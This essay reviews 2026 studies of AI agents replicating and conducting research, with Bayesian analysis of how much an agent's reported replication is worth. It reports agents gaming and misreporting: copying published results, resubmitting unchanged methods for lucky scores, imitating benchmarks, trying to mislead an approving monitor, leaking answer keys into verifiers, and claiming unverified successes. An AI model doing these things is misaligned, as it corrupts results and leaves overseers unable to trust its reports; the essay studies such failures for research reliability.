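An agent that never sees the published results cannot adjust its work to match them. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues applied this idea to 48 economics and political science papers. In early versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them, and in the final version the agent does not see the paper at all.

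One language model reads the paper and writes a description of its methods, leaving out all findings. Another copies the results tables with every cell left blank. The agent receives the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes a program to fill in each table. Automated checks then search the agent's record for forbidden files or websites and for numbers it typed in without computing. Kohler and colleagues call this reproduction, but it counts as replication here because the agent writes the analysis from a description.

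The grading needs no LLM judge, because each cell has a known answer. A number within 2% of the original gets an A, and one within 20% gets a B. The grades continue down to E, which also covers any number with the wrong sign. An F means the agent produced no number. For example, a result of 0.210 where the paper has 0.203 is 3.4% off and gets a B.

The three best agents' main estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best, but only in one of the three harnesses that Kohler and colleagues tried. In that harness it used far more tokens, which made the runs longer and more expensive. GPT-5.4's results therefore also depend on the software around the model and how much work that software allows.

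Other researchers had already rerun the original code for all 48 papers and obtained the published numbers. When an agent's number differs, the cause must lie somewhere between the original code and the agent's code, and Kohler and colleagues try to locate it. For every cell graded B or lower, a language model compares the two programs and finds the step at which they diverge. A second check assigns the difference to one of four causes. Here is what each might look like for an agent replicating the mean ablation in the IOI paper:

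| Cause | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Missing data | The authors did not release the sentences used for the averages |
| The paper does not match its code | The paper says "mean ablation" without saying which sentences the average covers |
| The description leaves something out | The paper names the sentences, but the model that summarised the methods dropped them |
| The agent does not follow the description | The agent sets the heads' outputs to zero instead |

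The four cases can produce the same wrong number, but they need different remedies. Only the last is a mistake by the agent that ran the experiment. The second would also cause problems for a human replicator. Miller and colleagues showed that a choice of this kind can substantially change a circuit's score.

Kohler and colleagues found that most errors came from papers that did not fully specify their methods, and fewer from agents that misunderstood or ignored the description. A low replication score can therefore partly reflect how well the papers are written. One weakness of this finding is that GPT-5.4 traced the errors to their causes and was also one of the models under test. Kohler and colleagues also needed the original code to see what the authors had done. Without it, nobody can be certain whether an agent misread a paper or filled a gap with a reasonable guess that differed from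 the authors' choice.

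## Research questions with no published answer

In every test described so far, the answer already existed in a paper, a compiled program or a catalogue of features before the agent started. An agent that can repeat a study might not have been able to do the original. Three experiments from 2026 gave agents questions that nobody had publicly answered. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one experiment and did well in another, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between those two results.

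### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorized the findings, whereas Claude had memorized those on the IOI circuit, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

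Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, which is close to interpretability, is whether a language model's "persona" can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights instead of steering its activations. The agent had to find a method for shifting traits, test whether the traits are independent of one another, and check whether they affect some behaviour it had not trained for.

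The second concerns transformers such as TabPFN, which take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows in a single pass. Their accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a drop without the correct labels and stays silent when the data change in ways that don't reduce accuracy. The method could use the model's activations and had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

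The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in language-model credit, separate GPU credit, and web access. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services and to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, add the sixth day, and ask for a more readable draft.

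| | Persona paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

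The persona agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, whereas training on harmful answers can. The tabular agent built an alarm that beat two established methods on artificially shifted data. On real shifts, the alarm's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the agent didn't test the established methods on those shifts.

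### Hypotheses dropped within hours

The persona agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then claimed in a paper that the model's internals offer no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this claim "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals does not show that no usable signal exists.

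The agents had rejected their ideas on thin evidence, mostly from small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. A small test can fail because the idea is wrong or because the test is too weak. Suppose an idea would raise a detector's success rate from 60% to 70%, and an agent tests each version on 50 separate cases. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about 18% of the time, so an agent that gives up after one such test will usually discard a good idea. These agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses and moved to a less interesting one each time a weak test failed.

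The agents' reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. For example, it objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's complaint. The serious objections came in long lists alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but the experiments themselves needed repair. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its prose "dense and heavily hedged".

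Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. They add that both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

One of the outside services, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend acceptance of early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *ScientistTwo* (2026) uses the same service to support a much more favourable claim about research agents. It reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met the service's standard for acceptance, and describes the system as performing at expert level. Every earlier system in that comparison failed, so the service does not approve everything. But it approved drafts of work that experts later firmly rejected, so its approval is weak evidence of expert quality.

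### Money left over, and money gone too soon

The two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both could check their remaining money, time and computing power at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human data.

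A rerun of the tabular question failed in the opposite way. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went to trying hypotheses before it tested one at scale, and it then had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, but that doesn't help it decide which experiments to spend money on.

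This rerun also makes underspending a less likely cause of the first two failures. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget and still produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution, although it made fuller use of real shifted data.

### How much two rejections can show

Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Any of these could have made them stricter. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who led the project, doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position in the debate on self-improving AI. The team published the reviews and the persona agent's paper, so other experts can judge that case. It withheld the tabular agent's paper because the original study was not yet public.

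The experiment also lacked a human control. The original authors had worked for months, and nobody gave a comparable researcher six days on the same question. The instructions required a paper, so an agent that found nothing could only write up a negative result. The harness bug also forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other. Each reset erased some of the agent's memory of the work, though the two papers were similarly poor.

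The study covers two questions and three main runs, which is too few to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. It is more informative about how they fail, because the same pattern appears in the logs across two models and two harnesses.

### A preprint server for 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment, which Maier (2026) covers in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and posted 936 studies to a shared server with their code and data.

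Times Higher Education names mechanistic interpretability as one of the main fields. Most experiments trained or probed open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is also the usual scale for circuit and feature studies. Neither account reports interpretability results separately, so the findings apply to the field only in aggregate.

The laboratories' staff were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. But *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (Báo Mới, 2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own involvement and nobody has fully verified those reports.

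Some agents recomputed the headline results of finished work from the saved output files, and every claim they tested came out the same. This is less demanding than reproduction because the agents did not rerun the experiments.

### Errors that a reader of the text cannot see

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At one point the referees stopped because their credit had run out, and the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

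- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key,
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover,
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

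Referees who read only the text did much worse. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation, so they hardly distinguished hidden weaknesses from acknowledged ones.

The journal also tested whether the referees' criticisms were right. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees had found all of these problems by reading the text alone, but the scripts were needed to show which ones overturned the conclusion.

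Running code helped less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, the same mistake the tabular agent made. In one case, an overloaded service returned thousands of error messages, and agents plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Rigour and novelty against human papers

Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models rate 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, with the authors' names removed. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives these average scores out of 10:

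| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' high marks for rigour call for a good deal of caution, because they may mostly reflect how careful a paper sounds. The Gemini judges read only the text, and the agents' own journal found overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Ahmad and colleagues tried 21 set-ups for judging papers from text alone, and every one failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

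Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, whose agents followed a set procedure for replication. Among the remaining 34, there was no statistically significant gap between the agents' scores and people's. The first laboratory had also started earlier than the rest, so the procedure may not explain the advantage. Maier does not say what the agents replicated with it.

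The difference in novelty was small in this comparison but very large in one by Ahmad and colleagues. They compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (training a model on new material without losing what it has already learned) with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept, problem setting or something similar, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. (Times Higher Education gives the human figure as 89% and does not mention that the comparison covers a single topic.) A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

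This second comparison favours people, because conference reviewers select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a similar tendency in 219,655 ideas from five agent systems and five language models. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from.

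### Ten problems with a score

Agents did much better in an experiment at Anthropic where they had a score to improve (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Their task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measure these behaviours, so the agents only had to find a training method that worked.

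Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. One round went like this:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, then chooses a new method.
2. It writes a short paper about the method. The harness locks the text before any result exists, so the agent cannot revise its reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
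4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum that all five agents can read.

For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Shares of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.32 but a geometric mean of 0.22, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the score zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

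On all ten problems, the top method also improved a benchmark withheld from the agents. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than the untrained model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The optimization in this test targeted those conversations, so they were no longer an independent test.

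### Against ideas that nobody could revise

The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues reasonably do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored. The researchers could not change anything after seeing the result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per problem, which inflates it. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points above the method's true value.

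The scoring rule also heavily penalized single attempts, because the score drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve or one ability is damaged. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the idea in an afternoon. The comparison supports the narrower claim that agents can test many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the researchers earned.

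The agents could also cheat to raise their scores. A monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approves proposals (some attempts fell into more than one category). None became the reported method for any problem. But Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents, so it may have missed tricks that it would consider acceptable.

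### How soon an agent could know that it was wrong

Anthropic's five agents together got scores for roughly 150 methods in at most 48 hours, or about one score per agent every hour and a half. A bad idea took half an hour to train and got a low score. The agents didn't need to understand why it had failed, because they could try something else and compare the scores.

In the shadow evaluations, agents also learned of failures early. The tabular agent knew within fourteen hours that its six approaches had failed their tests, and its reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. But it could not tell from the tests or the reviews whether the ideas were wrong or the experiments too weak, which it needed to know to choose the next step. Among the 936 agents, the quality of the feedback depended on the type of error. An agent could discover a leaked answer as soon as somebody ran the code, but an overinterpreted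 null result could stay in the abstract indefinitely.

Feedback is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic's agents only had to improve on an untrained model, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper worthy of a top conference. The harnesses also differed. Anthropic's started a fresh session for every method, which makes it easier to abandon a failing approach. A cleaner test would change only the feedback. The tabular question would suit such a test because an outside evaluator could score every proposed alarm on real shifted data that the agent never sees.

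*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, without such an evaluator, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Interpretability is only partly protected from this. An agent can get a faithfulness score for a proposed circuit within minutes, but that score does not test the agent's explanation of what the heads do.

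## What an agent's replication is worth, and what it means for the pace of research

An agent may report a successful replication because the finding holds, or because the agent made a mistake that happens to agree with the paper. How much the report should raise confidence in the finding depends on how often each happens. We can calculate the change using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

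### From a reported success to a probability

Write $T$ for "the finding is true", $F$ for "the finding is false" and $S$ for "the agent reports success". Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(T|S) = \frac{P(S|T)\,P(T)}{P(S)} \qquad\quad P(F|S) = \frac{P(S|F)\,P(F)}{P(S)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(S)$:

$$\frac{P(T|S)}{P(F|S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(S|T)}{P(S|F)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the rate of reported success on true findings, divided by the rate on false ones.

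Suppose a reader gives a published circuit a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the agent reports success on 80% of true findings and 10% of false ones. A reported success then multiplies the odds by 8, to 12 to 1, which raises the reader's estimate to 92%. If the agent instead reports success on 60% of false findings, a reported success multiplies the odds by only 1.33, to 2 to 1, and the estimate rises to 67%.

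Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such findings, 60 are true and 40 are false. The first agent reports success on 48 true findings and 4 false ones, so 92% of its 52 reported successes are on true findings. The second reports success on 48 true findings and 24 false ones, so the share is 67% of 72.

Better performance on true findings helps much less. If an agent never missed a true finding but still passed 10% of the false ones, the reader's confidence in a confirmed finding would be 94% instead of 92%. Tests with a reliable answer key, such as the compiled transformers, measure how often an agent recovers a true explanation. Measuring how often it confirms a false one requires testing it on false findings, such as Falck and colleagues' papers with altered claims.

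The value of a replication also depends on how likely the finding was to be true beforehand. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm To Sustain Trustworthy Science* (2026) cites a 2015 project that replicated only 36% of psychology studies with statistically significant results. A replication can miss a real effect, so 36% is not the share of findings that are true. But if a reader started from 36%, a successful replication by the first agent would raise the probability to 82%, while one by the second would raise it to only 43%, leaving the finding more likely false than true.

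### How a false finding passes

An agent that remembers the published answer can report success whether or not the answer is right, and Claude could recite most of the IOI circuit. Optimistic reporting has the same effect on the arithmetic: the experiment fails and the agent calls it a success anyway. If a share $s$ of runs would end in a reported success whatever the experiment showed, a success rate of $p$ becomes

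$$s + (1-s)\,p$$

This raises both rates, but it raises the lower one more. With the same assumed starting values as before:

| Share of runs that succeed regardless | Success rate, true findings | Success rate, false findings | Probability after a reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10% | 92% |
| 25% | 85% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the agent's report is worth nothing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that came close to this case. An agent guided only by its prompt claimed success on all eight tasks, and a check verified none of them. Eight tasks is a small sample, and an unverified result is not necessarily false. The gap between claimed and verified success closed once the researchers built verification into the system's architecture instead of relying on the agent's word. Outright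 contradictions between data and conclusions were much rarer in the thirty projects that Bai and colleagues examined, though the IOI circuit that retained −4.2% was one.

A judge can filter out false successes, but only if its mistakes differ from the agent's. The weaker agent reports success on 80% of true findings and 60% of false ones. If a judge approves 90% of its successes on true findings and 25% of those on false ones, the rates of approved success are 72% and 15%, and the probability that the finding is true rises from 67% to 88%. A judge from the same model family, which has memorized the same paper and accepts the same bad argument, might instead approve 90% of both kinds. The rates would then be 72% and 54%, and the probability would stay at 67%, so the judge's approval would add no evidence.

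Little is known about how much the errors of agents and judges overlap. Haklay and colleagues paired a Claude agent with a GPT-5 judge, but GPT-5 also recalled parts of the IOI circuit, so choosing a judge from a different developer does not guarantee independence. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites audits in which automated reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by language models and penalised critical statements and warnings about risk. Such penalties are particularly bad for replication, because an agent that honestly reports a doubtful result would score lower than one that hides the doubt. A developer who trains or selects agents by these scores would get agents that hide doubt more often.

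The same reasoning applies to repeated runs. If the better agent succeeds in two independent runs, each success multiplies the odds by 8, and the reader's confidence rises from 60% to 99%. If the two runs share every error, the second success adds no evidence, and confidence stays at the 92% reached after the first.

### When the replication fails

A failed replication by the better agent would be serious evidence against a paper. The agent fails on 20% of true findings and 90% of false ones, so a failure lowers the odds that a finding is true from 1.5 to 0.33, and the probability from 60% to 25%.

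Few agents are that competent. Suppose one still confirms only 10% of false findings but succeeds on just 30% of true ones, because its code crashes or it misreads the method. The odds after a failure are

$$1.5 \times \frac{0.70}{0.90} \approx 1.17$$

or 54%, a drop of six points. A success from the same agent would raise the probability to 82%. A clumsy but honest agent is therefore worth listening to when it succeeds and mostly uninformative when it fails.

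Replications fail for ordinary technical reasons often enough for this to matter. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a test in which leading agents could not reproduce language-modelling research code. It also cites an attempt to replicate eighteen published studies centred on language models, in which none of the studies whose code would run was fully reproduced. The second result may stem more from the papers than from whoever tried to replicate them, as did most of the errors that Kohler and colleagues traced.

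A positive control makes a failed replication more informative. Before concluding that the paper is wrong, the agent runs its pipeline on a case where the effect is certain, such as a compiled transformer with a known circuit. If the pipeline misses that circuit too, the pipeline is at fault.

### A true observation with a wrong explanation

"The finding" can also mean either an observation or its explanation. InceptionV1, an early image model, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as a neuron that detects two unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that interpretation at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, has withdrawn it. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that he looked again at the images and the neuron's connections and concluded that it detects a sharp, spreading V shape. Fox faces and some flames also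 activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it.

However many times an agent replicated the original observation, the results could not have separated the two explanations, because the neuron responds to cats and cars under both and the ratio between them is therefore 1. Cammarata found the new explanation by asking what the familiar images had in common. Testing it takes images for which the two explanations predict different responses, such as a fox's face or a rounded car. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents should generally spend their effort on experiments like this, which could prove a hypothesis wrong. It argues that making code easier to produce improves software because every version has to pass strong tests, whereas making analysis easier in an empirical science can just produce more plausible positive results.

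### The case for optimism

If checking a paper takes an agent an hour, replication can become routine. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) points out that an automated procedure that checks one paper could check hundreds or thousands, and proposes a system run by language models to flag possible problems. Social science suits this because many of its analyses follow a standard form. Goodfire has a more ambitious hope for interpretability. It expects "scaling laws" to emerge that would let a laboratory predict how much more interpretable a model becomes with a given amount of computing power, with agents doing much of the work.

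The most ambitious version is Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. It rejects superposition, the common hypothesis that networks have too few neurons and therefore pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers train sparse autoencoders largely to undo that packing. Cammarata thinks most neurons have one main function with related offshoots. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

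His argument has four steps, which thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes in a long review of the essay:

1. Networks group related things together and do little else, so researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them.
2. With current models and tools, that work goes much better than most people expect.
3. Understanding compounds, because each explained neuron constrains the explanation of its neighbours, as in a crossword.
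4. This might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term. Cammarata labels this step "highly speculative".

Cammarata wants to use agents in the second step, to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". According to DeepTech, his agents look at what activates a neuron, propose a function for it, follow its connections and search for counterexamples. They also examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs, which trace how neurons pass information towards an output. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, says success could help with alignment by letting developers turn down the parts of a model that produce deception and watch its internal state while people use it.

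Some of the evidence is good. In one test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents used written explanations to compose texts that should activate a neuron and similar texts that should not. Among the explanations that could be tested, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. These percentages count texts for a given neuron, not true and false findings, so they are not the two rates in the odds formula. In a related blind test, the agent composing the texts had no access to the neuron's activations or weights. Such tests score an explanation by the neuron's measured activation rather than an LLM's judgment, so being persuasive doesn't help a wrong explanation. They don't show how the neuron affects the output, which would require steering or ablation.

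The headline numbers are weaker. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles", the directions in which a neuron can respond, have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that he went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error for that sample is only four points, but the criterion changed along with the tools, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better agents. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for "one thing", and he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

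Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the threshold is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His other objection, which matters more for alignment, is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, and a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with another. An 11% error rate, though respectable for a description of a neuron, would be alarming in a guarantee that a model is not deceiving anyone.

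The audit also leaves out much of a transformer. The neurons it examines are in the MLP layers, while the IOI circuit consists of attention heads. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that he already considered MLPs fairly tractable and expected attention to need a different tool. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come. Nobody has independently replicated the results, so they would be a good target for another group's agents.

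### Eighteen checks a week

Chenhao Tan's view, from 2025, is that agents can already run the experiments and that the bottleneck is now "reviewing and trusting them". Bai and colleagues' human judges needed 2.2 hours per project. In a 40-hour week, one person can therefore review

$$\frac{40}{2.2} \approx 18$$

outputs and do nothing else. A hundred agents that each finish one study a week would occupy five or six full-time reviewers. Cammarata's approach needs a different kind of review, with many small claims instead of a few large ones, but the volume is worse. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. At one minute per explanation, a person would need 128 working weeks to read them all.

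How much checking slows research depends on how long the analysis used to take. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher 20 hours and the check takes 2.2. Even if an agent did the analysis instantly, the total time would fall from 22.2 hours to 2.2, a speed-up of about ten times. If the analysis used to take 200 hours, which is not unusual for a circuit, the maximum speed-up is about ninety times. Tan can therefore be right about the bottleneck while researchers still get much more done, but they could not run as many agents as they can afford and trust the results unchecked.

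Reviewers can also check a random sample of studies. If they check 18 from a large batch and find no serious fault, up to about 15% of the batch could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be acceptable for choosing what to study next, but a claim about whether a particular model is safe has to be checked itself.

*The Age of AI Agents* makes the problem look far larger. It uses estimates from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, of the length of task that agents complete half the time. That length doubled every seven months, and then every four months in 2024 and 2025. The paper calculates that if this continues for five years while people's capacity to check stays constant, the gap between output and verification could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000. The calculation wrongly assumes that the amount to verify grows in proportion to the length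 of the task. A circuit analysis that takes a month can end in one claim that a single ablation would refute. The calculation also assumes that checking won't be automated, which is the main point in dispute.

### What agents can take over from reviewers

Tan thinks automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation becomes automatic "to some extent". The disagreement is about how much of the evaluation can be automated.

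Bai and colleagues' evaluator is faster than a person but missed nearly a quarter of the problems that people found. With its current checklist, using it to decide which projects need a human reviewer would save reviewers little work, because over 90% of the thirty projects had at least one reproducibility failure. A useful filter would have to distinguish minor problems, such as duplicated code, from serious ones, such as a circuit that doesn't work.

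Ordinary software can confirm, without any human judgement, that a run took place, that it produced the reported number, and that the agent used the whole dataset. In mathematics, software can check an entire proof. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a system that proved a conjecture related to quantum computing on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, accepted it. Lean almost never accepts a proof of a false statement, so that rate in the odds formula is close to zero, and a person can believe the result without following the proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement given to Lean is the conjecture people care about.

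Interpretability has no equivalent of Lean for checking explanations. A partial substitute is to test what an explanation predicts, such as which texts will activate a neuron or what will happen when someone swaps two activations. An agent can run thousands of these tests against the model under study. People would then review the design of the test once instead of every result, which is probably the most promising way around the bottleneck. However, a flaw in that design could let thousands of wrong explanations pass.

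Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction within alignment research. They chose failures such as sycophancy because a benchmark rather than a fallible person decides whether a fix works, and they contrast this with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. Much of what people want from interpretability resembles the second kind. Tan adds a reason to be careful with automated reviewers, since he sees the field as a good place to study whether agents deliberately underperform or sabotage research. A reviewer built on the same model as a saboteur would be a poor safeguard. Falck and colleagues conclude that people should keep the skill of replicating papers even if agents become reliable at it, because otherwise nobody could audit the agents.

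### Is research speeding up?

METR's estimates concern the length of tasks that agents can complete, not the speed of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses speed more directly by modeling the feedback loops through which better AI helps to produce still better AI. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

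In a simplified loop with invented numbers, a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% increase in research output improves AI by 0.8%. The product of these effects is 0.4, so each round of improvement is 0.4 times as large as the one before. An initial 10% improvement leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and the acceleration would sustain itself.

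Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate from existing data that the loops are currently below that threshold but appear to be strengthening. AI can still contribute substantially to research below the threshold. In the invented example, the loop adds two-thirds to the original improvement without becoming self-sustaining.

They also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI systems might get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at other economically valuable work. The same caution applies to replication scores, because an agent can get better at matching published circuits, by recalling them or guessing well, without getting better at explaining new ones.

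METR's trend and Cunningham and colleagues' model describe AI in general, so they are not evidence that interpretability is moving faster. Chen and colleagues' results are closer to alignment, but they concern training methods with a benchmark to optimise. Bai and colleagues' checking times and Cammarata's neuron tests are more relevant to interpretability, but they do not measure its rate of progress. Counting the findings that survive an independent check, per month and per reviewer, would measure it. This count would also help settle whether interpretability can arrive in time to help alignment. That depends on how fast interpretability progresses relative to AI development, which the same agents can also accelerate.
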